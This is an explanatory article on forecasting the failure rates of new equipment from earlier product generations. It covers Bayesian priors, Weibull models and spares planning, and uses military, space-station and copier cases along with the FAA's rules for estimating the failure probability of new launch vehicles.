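# Forecasting the failures of new equipment from earlier product generations

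## The forecasting problem when no unit has yet run

Reliability forecasting estimates how often and when equipment will fail, usually from a record of its past failures. A new design has no such record, but its owner still has to order spares, staff repair shops and set money aside before the first unit runs. The forecast therefore has to draw on the predecessor (the model the new one replaces), other equipment of the same kind, and what engineers know about the changes.

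A navy that orders a new class of ship must decide how many spare engines to buy with it. Unused spares tie up money and storage, and an engine redesign can make them useless. If the navy buys too few, ships wait in port until a factory or repair yard can deliver. The *Maintainability, Availability & Operational Readiness Engineering Handbook* gives a Navy ship stocking up before a cruise as the typical case for a cost model that weighs unused parts against shortages.

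US military programmes have made both mistakes, sometimes at once. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that shortages of spare parts kept F-35 fighter aircraft from flying nearly 30 percent of the time between May and November 2018. The Defense Department had bought some sets of parts years ahead, but the aircraft changed in the meantime, and 44 percent of the parts bought for one Marine Corps deployment did not fit the deployed aircraft. F-35s could fly at least one of their missions 67 percent of the time in fiscal year 2021, but only 44 percent in fiscal year 2025. GAO reported that the recovery plan needs $13.7 billion more than earlier plans through 2031.

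The US Navy had similar trouble with the Littoral Combat Ship, a new class of small warship. When it joined the fleet, it had numerous mechanical failures, and contractor maintenance cost more than the Navy had expected, according to GAO. Crews that run short of parts can take working ones from one ship for use elsewhere. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2023) tracked this practice in ten ship classes whose upkeep problems worsened between fiscal years 2011 and 2021. Poor failure forecasts only partly explain these cases. The F-35 programme also had about 4,300 parts waiting for repair, a backlog that a better forecast would not have cleared by itself.

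### Failure rate and age

The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit per unit of operating time. Analysts often count operating time in unit-years. One engine running for a year makes one unit-year, and so do two engines running for six months each. If ten engines run for two years and have four failures in total, the estimated rate is 4/20 = 0.20 failures per unit-year. The reciprocal, five years, is the mean time between failures. At a constant rate, about 63 percent of units fail before reaching this mean, so it is not the lifespan of a typical unit.

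Failure rates are rarely constant over a product's life. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute NIST, describes the usual pattern as a bathtub curve. The rate starts high and drops quickly, typically over several weeks to a few months, then stays roughly level for most of the useful life and rises again as materials wear out.

The commonest mathematical description of lifetimes is the Weibull distribution. It gives the probability that a unit fails by age $t$ as

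$$F(t) = 1 - \exp\left[-\left(\frac{t}{\eta}\right)^{\beta}\right]$$

where $\eta$ is the scale, the age by which about 63 percent of units have failed, and $\beta$ is the shape. The failure rate among units still running at age $t$ is

$$h(t) = \frac{\beta}{\eta}\left(\frac{t}{\eta}\right)^{\beta-1}$$

so a shape below 1 means that failures become rarer with age, a shape of exactly 1 means a constant rate, and a shape above 1 means wear-out. A single Weibull curve can only rise, fall or stay flat, so an analyst who wants the whole bathtub has to combine at least two.

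NIST gives the example of a car fuel pump with shape 1.5 and scale 8,000 hours, in a car that runs 800 hours a year. After five years $t/\eta$ is 0.5, and the formula gives a failure probability of about 30 percent. Only about 3 percent of the pumps fail in the first year, but nearly 10 percent of those still working at the start of the fifth year fail during it. A garage that stocked pumps according to first-year demand would have only about a third of what it needed in the fifth year.

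Field data are also censored, meaning that some units have not yet failed when the analyst looks. For each of these, the analyst knows only that its lifetime exceeds its present age. Leaving out the survivors would badly bias the result. In the example of ten engines, the four that failed did so within two years, so their average age at failure is under two years no matter how long the other six last. In the likelihood, each failed unit should contribute the probability density at its age of failure, and each survivor should contribute $1-F(t)$, the probability of lasting at least to its present age $t$.

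### Why the ordinary methods fail

A time-series model extrapolates from past values, and an engine that has never run has none. Fitting a Weibull distribution also fails, though less obviously. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. If no unit has failed, the data are most probable under a model in which engines never fail, so the estimate of the scale parameter goes to infinity.

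Methods built to forecast failures also need data from the population in question. Lewis-Beck, Tian and Meeker (2021), in *Prediction of Future Failures for Heterogeneous Reliability Field Data*, distinguish within-sample prediction, which uses early failures in a group of units to forecast later ones in the same group, from new-sample prediction, which uses data from one group to forecast failures among other units from the same population. Their formulas for a single group assume at least one failure. They also warn against relying on large-sample theory for prediction intervals (ranges meant to contain a future observation with a stated probability) when failures are few. Earlier analysts of cracked tubes in nuclear steam generators had so few failures that they pooled data from many plants and treated the Weibull shape as known and equal at all of them.

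Engineers can also provoke failures by running units hotter or harder than normal and converting the results to normal operating conditions. For failures driven by temperature, the conversion depends on the activation energy, a measure of how strongly heat speeds up the failure process. NIST calculates that a part ages 133 times faster at 125°C than at 25°C if the activation energy is 0.5 electronvolts, and 17,597 times faster if it is 1.0. Engineers can't estimate the activation energy from a test at only one temperature, so they have to take it from experience with similar parts, which again means earlier equipment.

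### From no operation to the first failures

The usefulness of the new equipment's own record depends on how much its units have run. Before any unit has run, the record provides no information about the failure rate, so any rate is compatible with the data.

Once units have run without failing, their record puts an upper bound on the failure rate. At a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of no failures in $T$ unit-years is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives $\lambda = -\ln(0.05)/T$, or about $3/T$. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure with a probability above 95 percent, so $3/T$ is an upper bound at 95 percent confidence. If ten engines run for a year without failing, the rate is probably below 0.30 a year. This bound is weak. If the predecessor failed 0.20 times a year, the new engine could fail up to 50 percent more often and still be within the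 bound, and an engine exactly as reliable as the predecessor would run ten unit-years without a failure about 14 percent of the time. Showing that the rate is below 0.02 a year would take 150 failure-free unit-years.

The ceiling also depends on the assumption of a constant failure rate and can be worthless for engines that wear out. Suppose the engines follow a Weibull distribution with shape 3 and scale ten years. The chance that any of the ten fails in its first year is about 1 percent, but by age twelve each engine's failure rate is 0.43 a year, well above the ceiling of 0.30.

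A few early failures allow only a rough estimate. In NIST's example, a system runs for 800 hours and fails twice. The estimated mean time between failures is 400 hours, and the 90 percent confidence interval runs from 127 to 2,251 hours. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of failures, so testing more units helps only to the extent that it produces more failures. A test in which 5 of 10 units fail is more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 do. It is also impossible to tell from the number of early failures alone whether they come from manufacturing defects that will soon disappear from the fleet or from a design that is worse than its predecessor.

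### Prior and posterior

Bayesian statistics lets an analyst start from the record of earlier equipment and rely more on the new equipment's record as it grows. The analyst first writes down a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown failure rate before any new data arrive. Bayes' rule then turns the prior into a posterior, the distribution updated with the new data.

The gamma distribution is the convenient prior for a failure rate $\lambda$. Its density is proportional to $\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda}$, with mean $a/b$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{a}/b$. If failures occur at a constant rate, the probability of $r$ failures in $T$ unit-years is proportional to $\lambda^{r}e^{-\lambda T}$. Multiplying the two gives another gamma distribution, with $a+r$ in place of $a$ and $b+T$ in place of $b$. The prior therefore acts like an imaginary service record of $a$ failures in $b$ unit-years,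 to which the real record is added.

Suppose the navy judges that its knowledge of earlier engines is equivalent to seeing 4 failures in 20 unit-years. The prior mean is then 0.20 failures per engine per year, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the ten new engines run for a year without a failure, the posterior is equivalent to 4 failures in 30 unit-years, with a mean of 4/30 = 0.13. If three engines had failed that year, the posterior mean would have been 7/30 = 0.23, whereas the estimate from the new record alone would have been 0.30.

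The weight of the prior matters as much as its mean. A prior worth 0.4 failures in 2 unit-years also has a mean of 0.20, but after the same failure-free year it drops to 0.4/12 = 0.03, a quarter of the estimate from the heavier prior. With no failures observed, the data cannot show which weight was right. Using the predecessor's full record as the prior would give far too much confidence about a different engine. An old engine with 400 failures in 2,000 unit-years, for example, would give a standard deviation of only 0.01. One remedy is to count the predecessor's data as worth less than the same amount of data on the new product, which is called discounting. Another is to measure how much past engine types differed from one another, as statisticians have done with naval engines by using production era, the period in which an engine was designed or built.

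A forecast of failures, as opposed to a forecast of the rate, has to include chance as well. Say the ten engines will run for five years, making 50 unit-years, and the navy has only its original prior. The expected number of failures is 50 × 0.20 = 10. If the navy knew the rate exactly, the count would follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for random events at a constant rate, with variance 10 and standard deviation 3.2. Uncertainty about the rate adds $50^2 \times 4/20^2 = 25$ to the variance, for a total of 35 and a standard deviation of 5.9. The resulting distribution is the negative binomial, and the probability of exactly $k$ failures in $t$ future unit-years is

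$$P(N=k) = \binom{k+a-1}{k}\left(\frac{b}{b+t}\right)^{a}\left(\frac{t}{b+t}\right)^{k}$$

The difference affects how many spares to order. If every failure uses up one engine, a navy that was sure of its 0.20 would buy 15 spares for a 95 percent chance of having enough. Under the actual prior, 15 would be enough only about 84 percent of the time, and the navy would need 21 for a 95 percent chance.

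### Level, course over age, and spread

A forecast for buying spares needs three things, starting with the failure rate, or roughly how many failures to expect per unit-year. Estimates made before service can be too high or too low. Owens and de Weck (2018), in *International Space Station Operational Experience and its Impacts on Future Mission Supportability*, compared the rates that engineers had assigned to 50 life-support parts before operation with the rates after years in orbit. The early estimates were too high for half the parts and too low for 18 percent; the rest had run too little to justify a revision. The largest error was for a pump in the urine processor. The first pump failed after about 12 percent of its predicted mean time between failures, which had a probability of only about 0.15 if the prediction was right. After nine failures, the estimated rate was nearly 7.8 times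 the original.

For a 1,200-day Mars mission, a 99.5 percent chance of having enough spares required 14,335 kg under the old rates and 9,748 kg under the revised ones. The heavier load would also have been riskier, because it held too many of the wrong parts. A plan based on the old rates and meant to give a 99 percent chance of having enough spares would actually have given an 89.1 percent chance. Some of the gap may reflect real improvement, since designers changed parts along the way and the data cannot separate the effect of better hardware from that of better knowledge of the rates.

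How the failure rate changes with age determines when failures occur, and so which year's budget must cover them. *Reliability Considerations for the Operation of Large Accelerator User Facilities (2016)*, on running particle accelerators, shows that for parts that wear out, spending on spares stays well below its long-run average until about half the expected lifetime has passed. It rises above the average as the original parts reach the end of their lives together, then swings around the average before settling. An owner who bases the budget on the early years will have too little money when the whole fleet needs parts.

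A forecast's spread has to cover uncertainty about the failure rate as well as chance. Owens, de Weck and colleagues (2017), in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in Mission Supportability Assessment*, planned spares for a 1,100-day Mars mission twice, once treating the failure rates as known and once allowing for uncertainty about them. The plan that ignored this uncertainty had less than a 10% chance of meeting its own target. Parts that fail less often than expected do not make up for one that fails more often, because that one part can leave the system without a spare it needs. Operating experience narrows the spread, but a significant redesign can widen it again by making that experience less relevant.

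## Deciding which earlier equipment is comparable

Before forecasting from earlier equipment, the analyst must choose a comparison set, the equipment judged similar enough to inform the forecast. This choice can change the forecast more than any later calculation. For example, of 67 first flights of rockets built by new operators, 19 failed, which gives a forecast of 28 percent. In one subgroup of 14 of these flights, 10 failed, which gives 71 percent. Changing the statistical method makes much less difference, since two common Bayesian estimates for the subgroup are 70 and 69 percent.

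Narrowing the set of comparable equipment makes it more relevant but leaves less data. The navy could compare its new engines only with earlier ones from the same manufacturer, of similar power, on similar ships, which might leave two or three types with a handful of failures between them. Or it could use every engine in the fleet and have hundreds of failures, many from engines that do quite different work. Adding data reduces the uncertainty about the average of the set, but the new engine may be far from that average. Based on the 67 rocket flights, the failure probability is between about 19 and 40 percent with 95 percent probability, and based on the 14 flights, it is between 45 and 89 percent. The first range is half as wide, but it is wrong if the next rocket resembles the 14, and more flights by unlike rockets would only narrow it around the wrong number.

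### The US rule for rockets with fewer than two flights

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial space launches in the United States, faces this problem whenever a company applies to fly a new rocket. An operator may launch only if the expected number of casualties among the public is at most 1 in 10,000 (0.0001). The expected number is roughly the probability of a failure multiplied by the casualties an average failure would cause. If an average failure would cause 0.0002 casualties, a failure probability of 28 percent gives 0.000056 expected casualties, which is within the limit. A probability of 71 percent gives 0.000142, and the operator has to change something, such as the flight path, before it can launch.

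Under section 450.131 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the failure probability estimate for a vehicle or stage with fewer than two flights must account for all previous flights of "vehicles developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances". The section does not define "similar circumstances". Once a vehicle has flown twice, the estimate must account for all of its own flights in a statistically valid manner. This was the wording in the eCFR's *Subpart C—Safety Requirements* in August 2026.

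The FAA explained the phrase in a draft advisory circular, *Probability of Failure Analysis*. The public could comment on the draft from 25 August to 24 September 2025, according to the FAA's Federal Register notice, *Advisory Circular No. 450.131-1, Probability of Failure* (2025). The FAA does not appear to have issued a final version, as the circular was still not on its list of issued circulars, *Commercial Space Advisory Circulars (ACs)*, in April 2026. Even a final version would not bind operators, who may propose other methods.

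The regulation may also change. Section 450.131 belongs to Part 450, which has covered all launch and reentry licensing since March (FAA, 2026). In November, the FAA proposed three changes to Part 450, all about flight aborts and the reentry of uncontrolled vehicles (Jspace News, *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules*, 2026). None of them concerns the choice of similar vehicles. A broader overhaul is due in 2027, according to Ryan's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (2026).

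### From one number for every rocket to two groups

In 2000 the FAA proposed, in effect, to treat all rockets as comparable, whoever built them. It would have assigned every launch vehicle a failure probability of 0.31 for its first 15 flights and 0.10 for the next 15, and then used the vehicle's own record.

Five years later, the FAA took a more flexible approach in its *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005). An analyst could consider five factors in deciding which earlier vehicles were similar: the vehicle's design, how its developer built and tested it, the team's experience, the results of similar vehicles from the same operator, and the country. The FAA acknowledged that sorting the launch record by all five might be impractical because there were so few new rockets.

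A working group of the FAA and the US Air Force found that a developer's experience mattered a great deal. Between 1980 and 2002, launch operators worldwide that had never had a success failed in 8 of 11 attempts (73 percent), while experienced developers failed in 5 of 18 (28 percent). The group counted a developer as experienced if it had produced at least one vehicle with a demonstrated failure probability of 33 percent or less.

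The guide's method deliberately errs on the high side. For a vehicle's first two flights, the analyst uses the upper end of a 60 percent confidence interval for the failure probability in the comparison set, which is about 86 percent for the inexperienced group and 40 percent for the experienced one. The FAA could then adjust this figure for the operator's experience and other circumstances. A smaller comparison set led to a higher estimate, because fewer flights widen the interval and raise its upper end.

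### How the draft circular selects similar flights

The FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis* replaces the short list of factors with a procedure in five steps:

1. The operator defines criteria for similar vehicles and gathers their flights.
2. It divides those flights into phases, such as a stage burn or a stage separation, in the same way as its own flight.
3. It decides how to score each outcome as a success, a failure or a partial failure.
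4. It checks whether the criteria from the first step are meaningful, for example with a test of statistical significance.
5. It fixes the final set, and may give some flights less weight than others.

Section 450.131 defines failure in terms of public safety, so a rocket that drops debris outside the planned area has failed even if it delivers its satellite, while one that puts a dead satellite into the right orbit has not. An operator scoring past launches therefore can't simply copy success rates from a public list. Public sources also contain little information about root causes, so the FAA wants operators to justify whatever they assume about missing details.

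Each phase of flight can have its own comparison set. A winged vehicle returning from orbit might be compared with capsules while heat and loads are high, but not during the glide to the runway. Forecasters can also apply this idea to single components and forecast from the records of individual parts, as NASA has done for rockets.

The criteria fall into three groups. The first concerns the vehicle, including its propellants, boosters, control systems and heat shielding, how often earlier vehicles have demonstrated the same technology, and the vehicle's flight history. First flights fail more often than later ones because they expose design and manufacturing defects. The most-flown copies of a reusable vehicle may also fail more often because they are the first to wear out.

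The FAA suggests treating a vehicle with many failures as more similar to other vehicles with many failures. This criterion is troublesome because it selects the comparison set by its outcomes, so the set's record is bound to resemble the vehicle's own. If a rocket has flown only once, a failure could lead the operator to choose a set of poor performers, and a success a set of good ones.

The second group concerns how the developer pursues reliability. Developers that fly early and learn from crashes, an approach the FAA calls "fail fast, fail forward", have more failures at first than those that try to remove weaknesses before launch, as US government programmes traditionally did. Outsiders can rarely inspect a company's engineering, so the FAA lists indirect signs: the standards to which the company certified its systems, its safety margins, whether an independent body reviewed the mission,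 and the value of the payload. Payload value is a useful sign because a customer with an expensive satellite has presumably checked the rocket with some care.

The third group concerns the organisation, including the independence of its safety staff, its audits, training and staff turnover, and the developer's experience. Only experience with the same kind of equipment counts, so building launch vehicles does not count as experience for reentry vehicles, nor does building amateur rockets for orbital ones.

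### When a vehicle's own past stops counting

The same question arises within one family of rockets, since a design can change so much that its early flights describe a different machine. The FAA gives SpaceX's Falcon 1, Falcon 9 v1.0 and Falcon 9 v1.1 as examples of significant upgrades, as well as the step from Atlas I and II to Atlas V. Changes that can make old flights less relevant, or irrelevant, include:

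- a new stage, or a stage of a meaningfully different size
- a different structural design, type of propulsion or control system
- a design change that brings a large gain in performance
- new material properties in safety-critical parts such as heat shields
- a new developer
- a new combination of stages that have flown before, but never together

The old record should still count after smaller changes, such as a new joint or a refined guidance algorithm, and usually after repairs that follow an accident. If an operator could remove each failure from its record after fixing the cause, it would soon have a perfect record even if its rockets crashed often. The FAA does allow a lower weight for old flights when there is enough evidence that the fix worked.

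The weights run from 0, for a flight that is not at all similar, to 1, for a flight equivalent to one by the new vehicle. One simple way to apply them is a weighted average. If $x_i$ is 1 when flight $i$ failed and 0 when it succeeded, and $w_i$ is its weight, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

In the rocket data, the worst subgroup had 10 failures in 14 flights, and the other 53 flights had 9. Suppose a new rocket clearly belongs with the worst subgroup, so the analyst gives those 14 flights full weight and the other 53 a weight $w$. The estimated failure probability is then $(10+9w)/(14+53w)$, which is 71 percent when $w$ is 0, 56 percent when $w$ is 0.1, 36 percent when $w$ is 0.5 and 28 percent when $w$ is 1. Weighting allows a compromise between a narrow and a broad comparison set, but the analyst still has to choose the weight, and no property of the rocket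 determines whether it should be 0.1 or 0.5. The estimate is most sensitive to $w$ when $w$ is small, so even a weight that seems negligible can change it substantially.

The operator also benefits from a lower failure probability, which makes it easier to stay within the casualty limit. At any of the five steps, the operator could favour the vehicle without making a false statement. This is a good reason for the FAA to want a statistical check on the criteria.

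### Comparing the subgroups

The 67 flights in the FAA's example of that check are the first two flights of new vehicles by new operators. The FAA sorted them into three groups, labelled high, medium and low, according to whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the vehicle used a brand-new engine.

For each group the method produces a probability distribution for the failure probability $p$. With engines, which fail at some rate per unit-year, the convenient distribution was the gamma. A launch either fails or succeeds, and the convenient distribution is the beta, whose density is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$ and whose mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Here $\beta$ is only a parameter of the distribution and has nothing to do with the Weibull shape. The FAA starts from a Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for an analyst who wants the data to dominate. It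 acts like half a failure and half a success seen in advance, so after $r$ failures and $s$ successes

$$\alpha = r + 0.5, \qquad \beta = s + 0.5$$

The high group has 10 failures and 4 successes, so $\alpha = 10.5$, $\beta = 4.5$, and the mean is 10.5/15, or 70 percent. The table also gives the range that contains 95 percent of each distribution.

| Group | Failures | Flights | Share that failed | 95 percent range |
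|---|---|---|---|---|
| All new vehicles by new operators | 19 | 67 | 28% | 19–40% |
| High | 10 | 14 | 71% | 45–89% |
| Medium | 4 | 27 | 15% | 5–31% |
| Low | 5 | 26 | 19% | 8–37% |

The analyst then plots the distributions and checks how much they overlap. The high group's curve barely overlaps the other two, and the chance that its true failure probability is below the low group's is well under 1 percent. The medium and low curves largely overlap. The medium group failed slightly less often than the low group, and there is about a one in three chance that its true failure probability is higher. The FAA concludes that the high group is distinct and that the other two are too similar to be separate categories. Merged, they have 9 failures in 53 flights, or 17 percent.

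A new operator's forecast now depends on a single classification, starting at about 71 percent if the operator is in the high group and about 17 percent if not.

### Whether the distinct group could be an accident

A difference between groups is weaker evidence if the analyst tried many ways of grouping the data before finding it. Suppose every new rocket had the same chance of failing and an analyst tried 20 independent yes-or-no criteria, each with a 5 percent chance of producing a "significant" difference by luck. The chance that at least one would do so is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 percent. The analyst could then report that one and explain it convincingly, since it is easy to think of reasons why almost any feature of a rocket might matter.

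The FAA has two safeguards against this. Criteria must rest on logical reasoning, so an operator may not, for instance, put every fourth flight in a separate group. The operator should also set a numerical threshold for significance. The five steps put the criteria before the test, but that order would help only if the operator did not already know the outcomes. Launch results are public, so anyone choosing criteria for similar rockets will have a good idea which ones failed. Even the FAA's simple example left room for choice, because its two yes-or-no questions make four combinations, which can be sorted into three groups in six ways.

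The high group stands up well to a simple version of this objection. If all 67 flights had been equally risky, a random 14 of them would have included at least 10 of the 19 failures only about once in 5,000 tries. An analyst would have had to try about 250 unrelated groupings to have a 5 percent chance of finding one so extreme, and it is unlikely that anyone tried that many.

That calculation treats the 67 flights as independent, but they probably are not, because many are the first and second flights of the same vehicle and share a design, a factory and a team. If both flights of a pair always ended the same way, the 14 flights would amount to 7 vehicles with 5 failures, compared with 4 or 5 failures among about 26 other vehicles. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in 100 tries, and an analyst who tried five groupings would have about a 5 percent chance of finding one by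 chance. Paired flights are probably only partly dependent, because teams fix things between flights.

The 2005 guide gives some support for using the developer's experience as a criterion. Its working group singled out experience two decades before the draft circular, so the FAA did not discover the criterion in the 67 flights. The support is limited because some of the same launches may be in both sets of data and the earlier result was weaker. If experience made no difference, a split at least as lopsided as 8 in 11 against 5 in 18 would occur about 2 times in 100. The guide named five factors for judging similarity, and if the working group had tested five criteria unrelated to reliability, the chance of at least one such split would have been about 11 percent.

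There is good reason to believe that some new operators are much riskier than others, but much less reason to trust the 71 percent failure rate. It rests on only 14 flights, and if two of the failures had been successes, it would be 57 percent. A group that an analyst singles out because it looks extreme tends to have had bad luck as well as a bad design, so its later record is likely to be somewhat better. The cleanest test would be to freeze the categories now and score only later launches. Until there are enough of those, an operator in the high group might reasonably use a figure between 71 percent and the overall 28 percent. Hierarchical models use the data to help set how far to move towards the overall rate.

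The categories also need revision as a vehicle's own record grows. The FAA wants operators to keep similar vehicles in the estimate even after the new vehicle has flown twice, and to drop them only when it has a long record that clearly differs from theirs. After a failure, a separate check shows whether the whole method needs review.

### Comparable in one respect only

Lewis-Beck and colleagues describe a forecast of cracking in steam-generator tubes that used data from many nuclear plants, but only for the Weibull shape. Sharing a shape assumes only that tubes at different plants wear out in the same pattern, not that every plant has the same number of cracked tubes. That assumption is easier to defend if the tubes crack for the same physical reason.

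The forecast still depends heavily on the shape parameter taken from other plants. Suppose 1 tube in 1,000 has cracked at a plant after five years, and the operator wants to know how many will have cracked by year fifteen. While few tubes have failed, the fraction cracked grows roughly as age to the power of the shape. Tripling the age therefore gives a forecast of 3 tubes in 1,000 if the shape is 1, 9 if it is 2 and 27 if it is 3. The plant's own record at year five cannot show which shape is right, because the fraction cracked so far is the same in all three cases.

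## Building the forecast part by part

Few new products are new throughout. An engine usually keeps many of its predecessor's parts, so the analyst can choose a comparison set for each part instead of one for the whole engine. Parts that carry over unchanged keep their field failure rates. For a modified part, engineers start from the old rate and raise or lower it to allow for the change. An entirely new part gets the average rate of its class, such as all electronic control units in the fleet. If the rates are constant and the failure of any part stops the engine, the engine's rate is a sum:

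$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \sum_{\text{carried over}} \lambda_i + \sum_{\text{modified}} m_j \lambda_j + \sum_{\text{new}} \lambda_k^{\text{class}}$$

Here $m_j$ is the factor by which engineers expect a change to multiply the old rate.

Suppose the navy's old engine failed 0.20 times a year: 0.07 from the fuel injection, 0.05 from the turbocharger, 0.03 from the control unit and 0.05 from everything else. The new engine changes the first three and keeps the rest. Its injection system runs at higher pressure, which engineers expect to cause 40 percent more failures, so the old injection rate is multiplied by 1.4. Its turbocharger has a new bearing. The old bearing caused 40 percent of turbocharger failures, and engineers expect the new one to prevent three quarters of those. The old turbocharger rate is therefore multiplied by 1 − 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.70. The control unit is entirely new, and similar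 units elsewhere in the fleet fail 0.04 times a year. The forecast is 0.05 + 0.098 + 0.035 + 0.04, or about 0.22 failures a year. More than half of that total depends on the two factors, 1.4 and 0.70. If the higher pressure doubled injection failures, the forecast would be 0.27.

The US military made this kind of comparison a formal task in *Logistic Support Analysis* (1983), a standard for planning how to keep new equipment running. Planners identify a baseline comparison system, which is the existing system, or combination of existing subsystems, closest to the new one in design, use and support. The baseline for a new patrol aircraft might combine the airframe of one type with the engines of another and the radar of a third. A later handbook, *MIL-HDBK-502A*, still lists comparative analysis among its activities.

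In electronics, the same procedure is called similar-item analysis. It is one of the approaches in IEEE 1413.1, an engineering society's guide to choosing prediction methods. The analyst finds equipment with a good service record, lists the significant differences from the new design and adjusts the failure rate for each. PTC's *Comparison of Data*, from a software company's reliability manual, recommends writing down the ground rules for these adjustments. One suggestion is to grade the technology in four steps, from well established to high risk, and give each grade a weight. Written rules stop engineers from justifying optimistic adjustments differently for each part, but the weights still depend on judgement.

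### Adjusting causes instead of whole parts

A single factor for the whole injection system is crude, because a design change may fix one cause of failure and worsen another. Mejia Sanchez (2014), in *Reliability Information and Testing Integration for New Product Design*, separates causes, such as fatigue, from failure modes, such as a leak. A "parent matrix" built from the predecessor's warranty records links causes to modes. Experts then supply a "parent factor" that multiplies the failure rate of each cause.

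Let $F_{c_i}$ and $F_{m_j}$ be the probabilities that cause $i$ and mode $j$ occur by the end of the warranty, and let $q_{ij}$ be the share of mode $j$ failures that come from cause $i$. Each entry in the parent matrix is

$$I_{ij} = \frac{F_{m_j}}{F_{c_i}}\, q_{ij}$$

With a parent factor $\gamma_i$ for each cause, the forecast for the new design is

$$F^*_{c_i} = 1 - e^{-\gamma_i \lambda_{c_i} t}, \qquad F^*_{m_j} = \sum_i I_{ij}\, F^*_{c_i}$$

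Mejia Sanchez applied this method to a new cylinder head gasket, which seals the joint between the block and the head of a diesel engine. Gas leaks in the old gasket had two causes: a nonstandard design, with a rate of 0.063 per warranty period, and fatigue, with a rate of 0.026. Four experts estimated how the new design would change each rate. Their average factors were 0.85 for the nonstandard design and 0.61 for fatigue, which lowered the rates to 0.053 and 0.016. These rates correspond to probabilities of 0.052 and 0.016 over the warranty period. The matrix entries linking the two causes to gas leaks were 0.996 and 0.948, so the forecast probability of a gas leak was 0.996 × 0.052 + 0.948 × 0.016, or about 0.067, compared with 0.085 for the old gasket. The experts expected a third cause, unreasonable dimensions, to become more common, with a factor of 1.12, but it led only to water leaks,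 which were very rare.

The uncertainty range around this forecast, 0.058 to 0.077, is probably too narrow. For the nonstandard design, one expert put the factor between 0.95 and 1.3, but the combined range for all four experts is about 0.77 to 0.93, entirely below that. Averaging the experts' estimates in this way treats their errors as independent, so the errors largely cancel. The method also assumes that the causes lead to the same failure modes in the same proportions as before, and the matrix leaves out any failure mode that the old gasket never had. Mejia Sanchez calls the result a baseline for early design rather than a robust predictor, and did not compare it with field failures of the new gasket.

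### Known part classes at Xerox

Copiers posed the same problem on a larger scale, since one machine could have more than 5,000 different parts. In the 1980s Xerox was developing the Failure Rate Estimating Device (FRED), a program meant to reproduce the reasoning of its spare-parts experts. *An Interesting Uncertainty-based Combinatoric Problem in Spare Parts Forecasting* (Bacon, 2013), a paper from that period that went online decades later, describes how the experts worked.

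The experts began by scanning the new design for familiar classes of parts, such as belts and bearings. Statistics from earlier copiers gave a low, a high and a best estimate of the failure rate for these classes. On average, the experts considered this enough to settle over two thirds of the decisions about which parts to stock as spares. That figure doesn't measure how many forecasts turned out right.

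For the other parts, the experts looked for sharp corners, unfamiliar materials, new manufacturing processes and heavy loads, and examined laboratory wear tests. They also adjusted class estimates up or down. For example, gears and pulleys in the main drive train had failed more often than other gears and pulleys, because small design errors there tended to push loads beyond what the parts could bear. Adding up the failures of individual parts would have missed some problems, because an assembly could go out of alignment while every part in it was sound.

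A precise forecast was not always worth the effort. Xerox could buy enough of a small, cheap part in one order to last the life of the whole fleet. The company kept a few of each large, expensive assembly in a central store, partly because design changes could make a large stock worthless.

Class averages also depend on the kind of data used to calculate them. Rajchel (2020), in *The Conceptual Design Reliability Prediction Method*, forecast the reliability of a generic launcher twice with the same parts and publications, once from records of successes and failures and once from failure rates over time. In the first forecast, some types of component seemed worth dropping, while in the second, all the options seemed equally good.

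### Why random failure rates add and wear-out rates do not

To calculate the failure rate of an assembly, the Xerox experts first classified each failure mode as random or wear-out. They then added up the random rates and added only the highest wear-out rate to that sum.

The rates of random failures add because these failures can happen at any age. If two parts have constant rates $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the probability that both survive to time $t$ is $e^{-\lambda_1 t} \times e^{-\lambda_2 t} = e^{-(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)t}$, which is the survival probability of a single item with rate $\lambda_1+\lambda_2$.

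If a technician replaces the whole assembly at the first failure, the part that wears out first determines how often the assembly is replaced. Suppose a belt lasts about 100,000 copies and a roller about 150,000. The belt always fails first, and the technician replaces the roller along with it, so the assembly needs replacing about every 100,000 copies.

Both rules are extreme cases of one formula. If the parts have Weibull lifetimes with the same shape $\beta$, and $r_i$ is the replacement rate that part $i$ would have alone, the assembly's replacement rate is

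$$r = \left(\sum_i r_i^{\beta}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For an assembly of three parts with rates of 10, 6 and 4 replacements per million copies, the combined rate is 20 at a shape of 1, where failures are random, and 10.9 at a shape of 3. As the shape grows, lifetimes become more predictable and the combined rate approaches 10, the highest of the three. Taking the highest rate is therefore a good approximation only when wear-out is strong. Even then, it fails if the technician replaces only the broken part, because each part wears out on its own schedule and the long-run total is 20 whatever the shape.

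The experts often did not know whether a failure was random or wear-out. With $n$ uncertain failure modes, there are $2^n$ ways to classify them. The three parts above can be classified in eight ways, which give assembly rates of 10, 14, 16 or 20. A wrong classification could therefore double the order for spares even if every individual rate was right. When the experts could not settle the classification any other way, they compared the cost of further tests with the cost of stocking the wrong number of spares.

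### NASA's estimate for a new rocket

Part-level rates also let an analyst account for complexity. A rocket with five engines has more parts that can fail than one with two, and an average over past rockets ignores the difference. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely (2018) developed an estimate for NASA that accounts for complexity. They used only the first two flights of new US vehicles since 1980 from developers with at least five successful launches.

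These vehicles failed on 15 of 151 flights, or about 10 percent, with a 90 percent range from 1 in 16 to 1 in 7. The rate for new operators in the FAA's example was much higher, at 28 percent. Experience probably explains some of the gap, and so does a broad definition of "new". A vehicle counted as new if it had a different upper stage or set of strap-on boosters, so nine versions of the Atlas V and nine of the Delta IV are counted separately. Many of the 151 flights therefore used rockets made mostly of proven parts.

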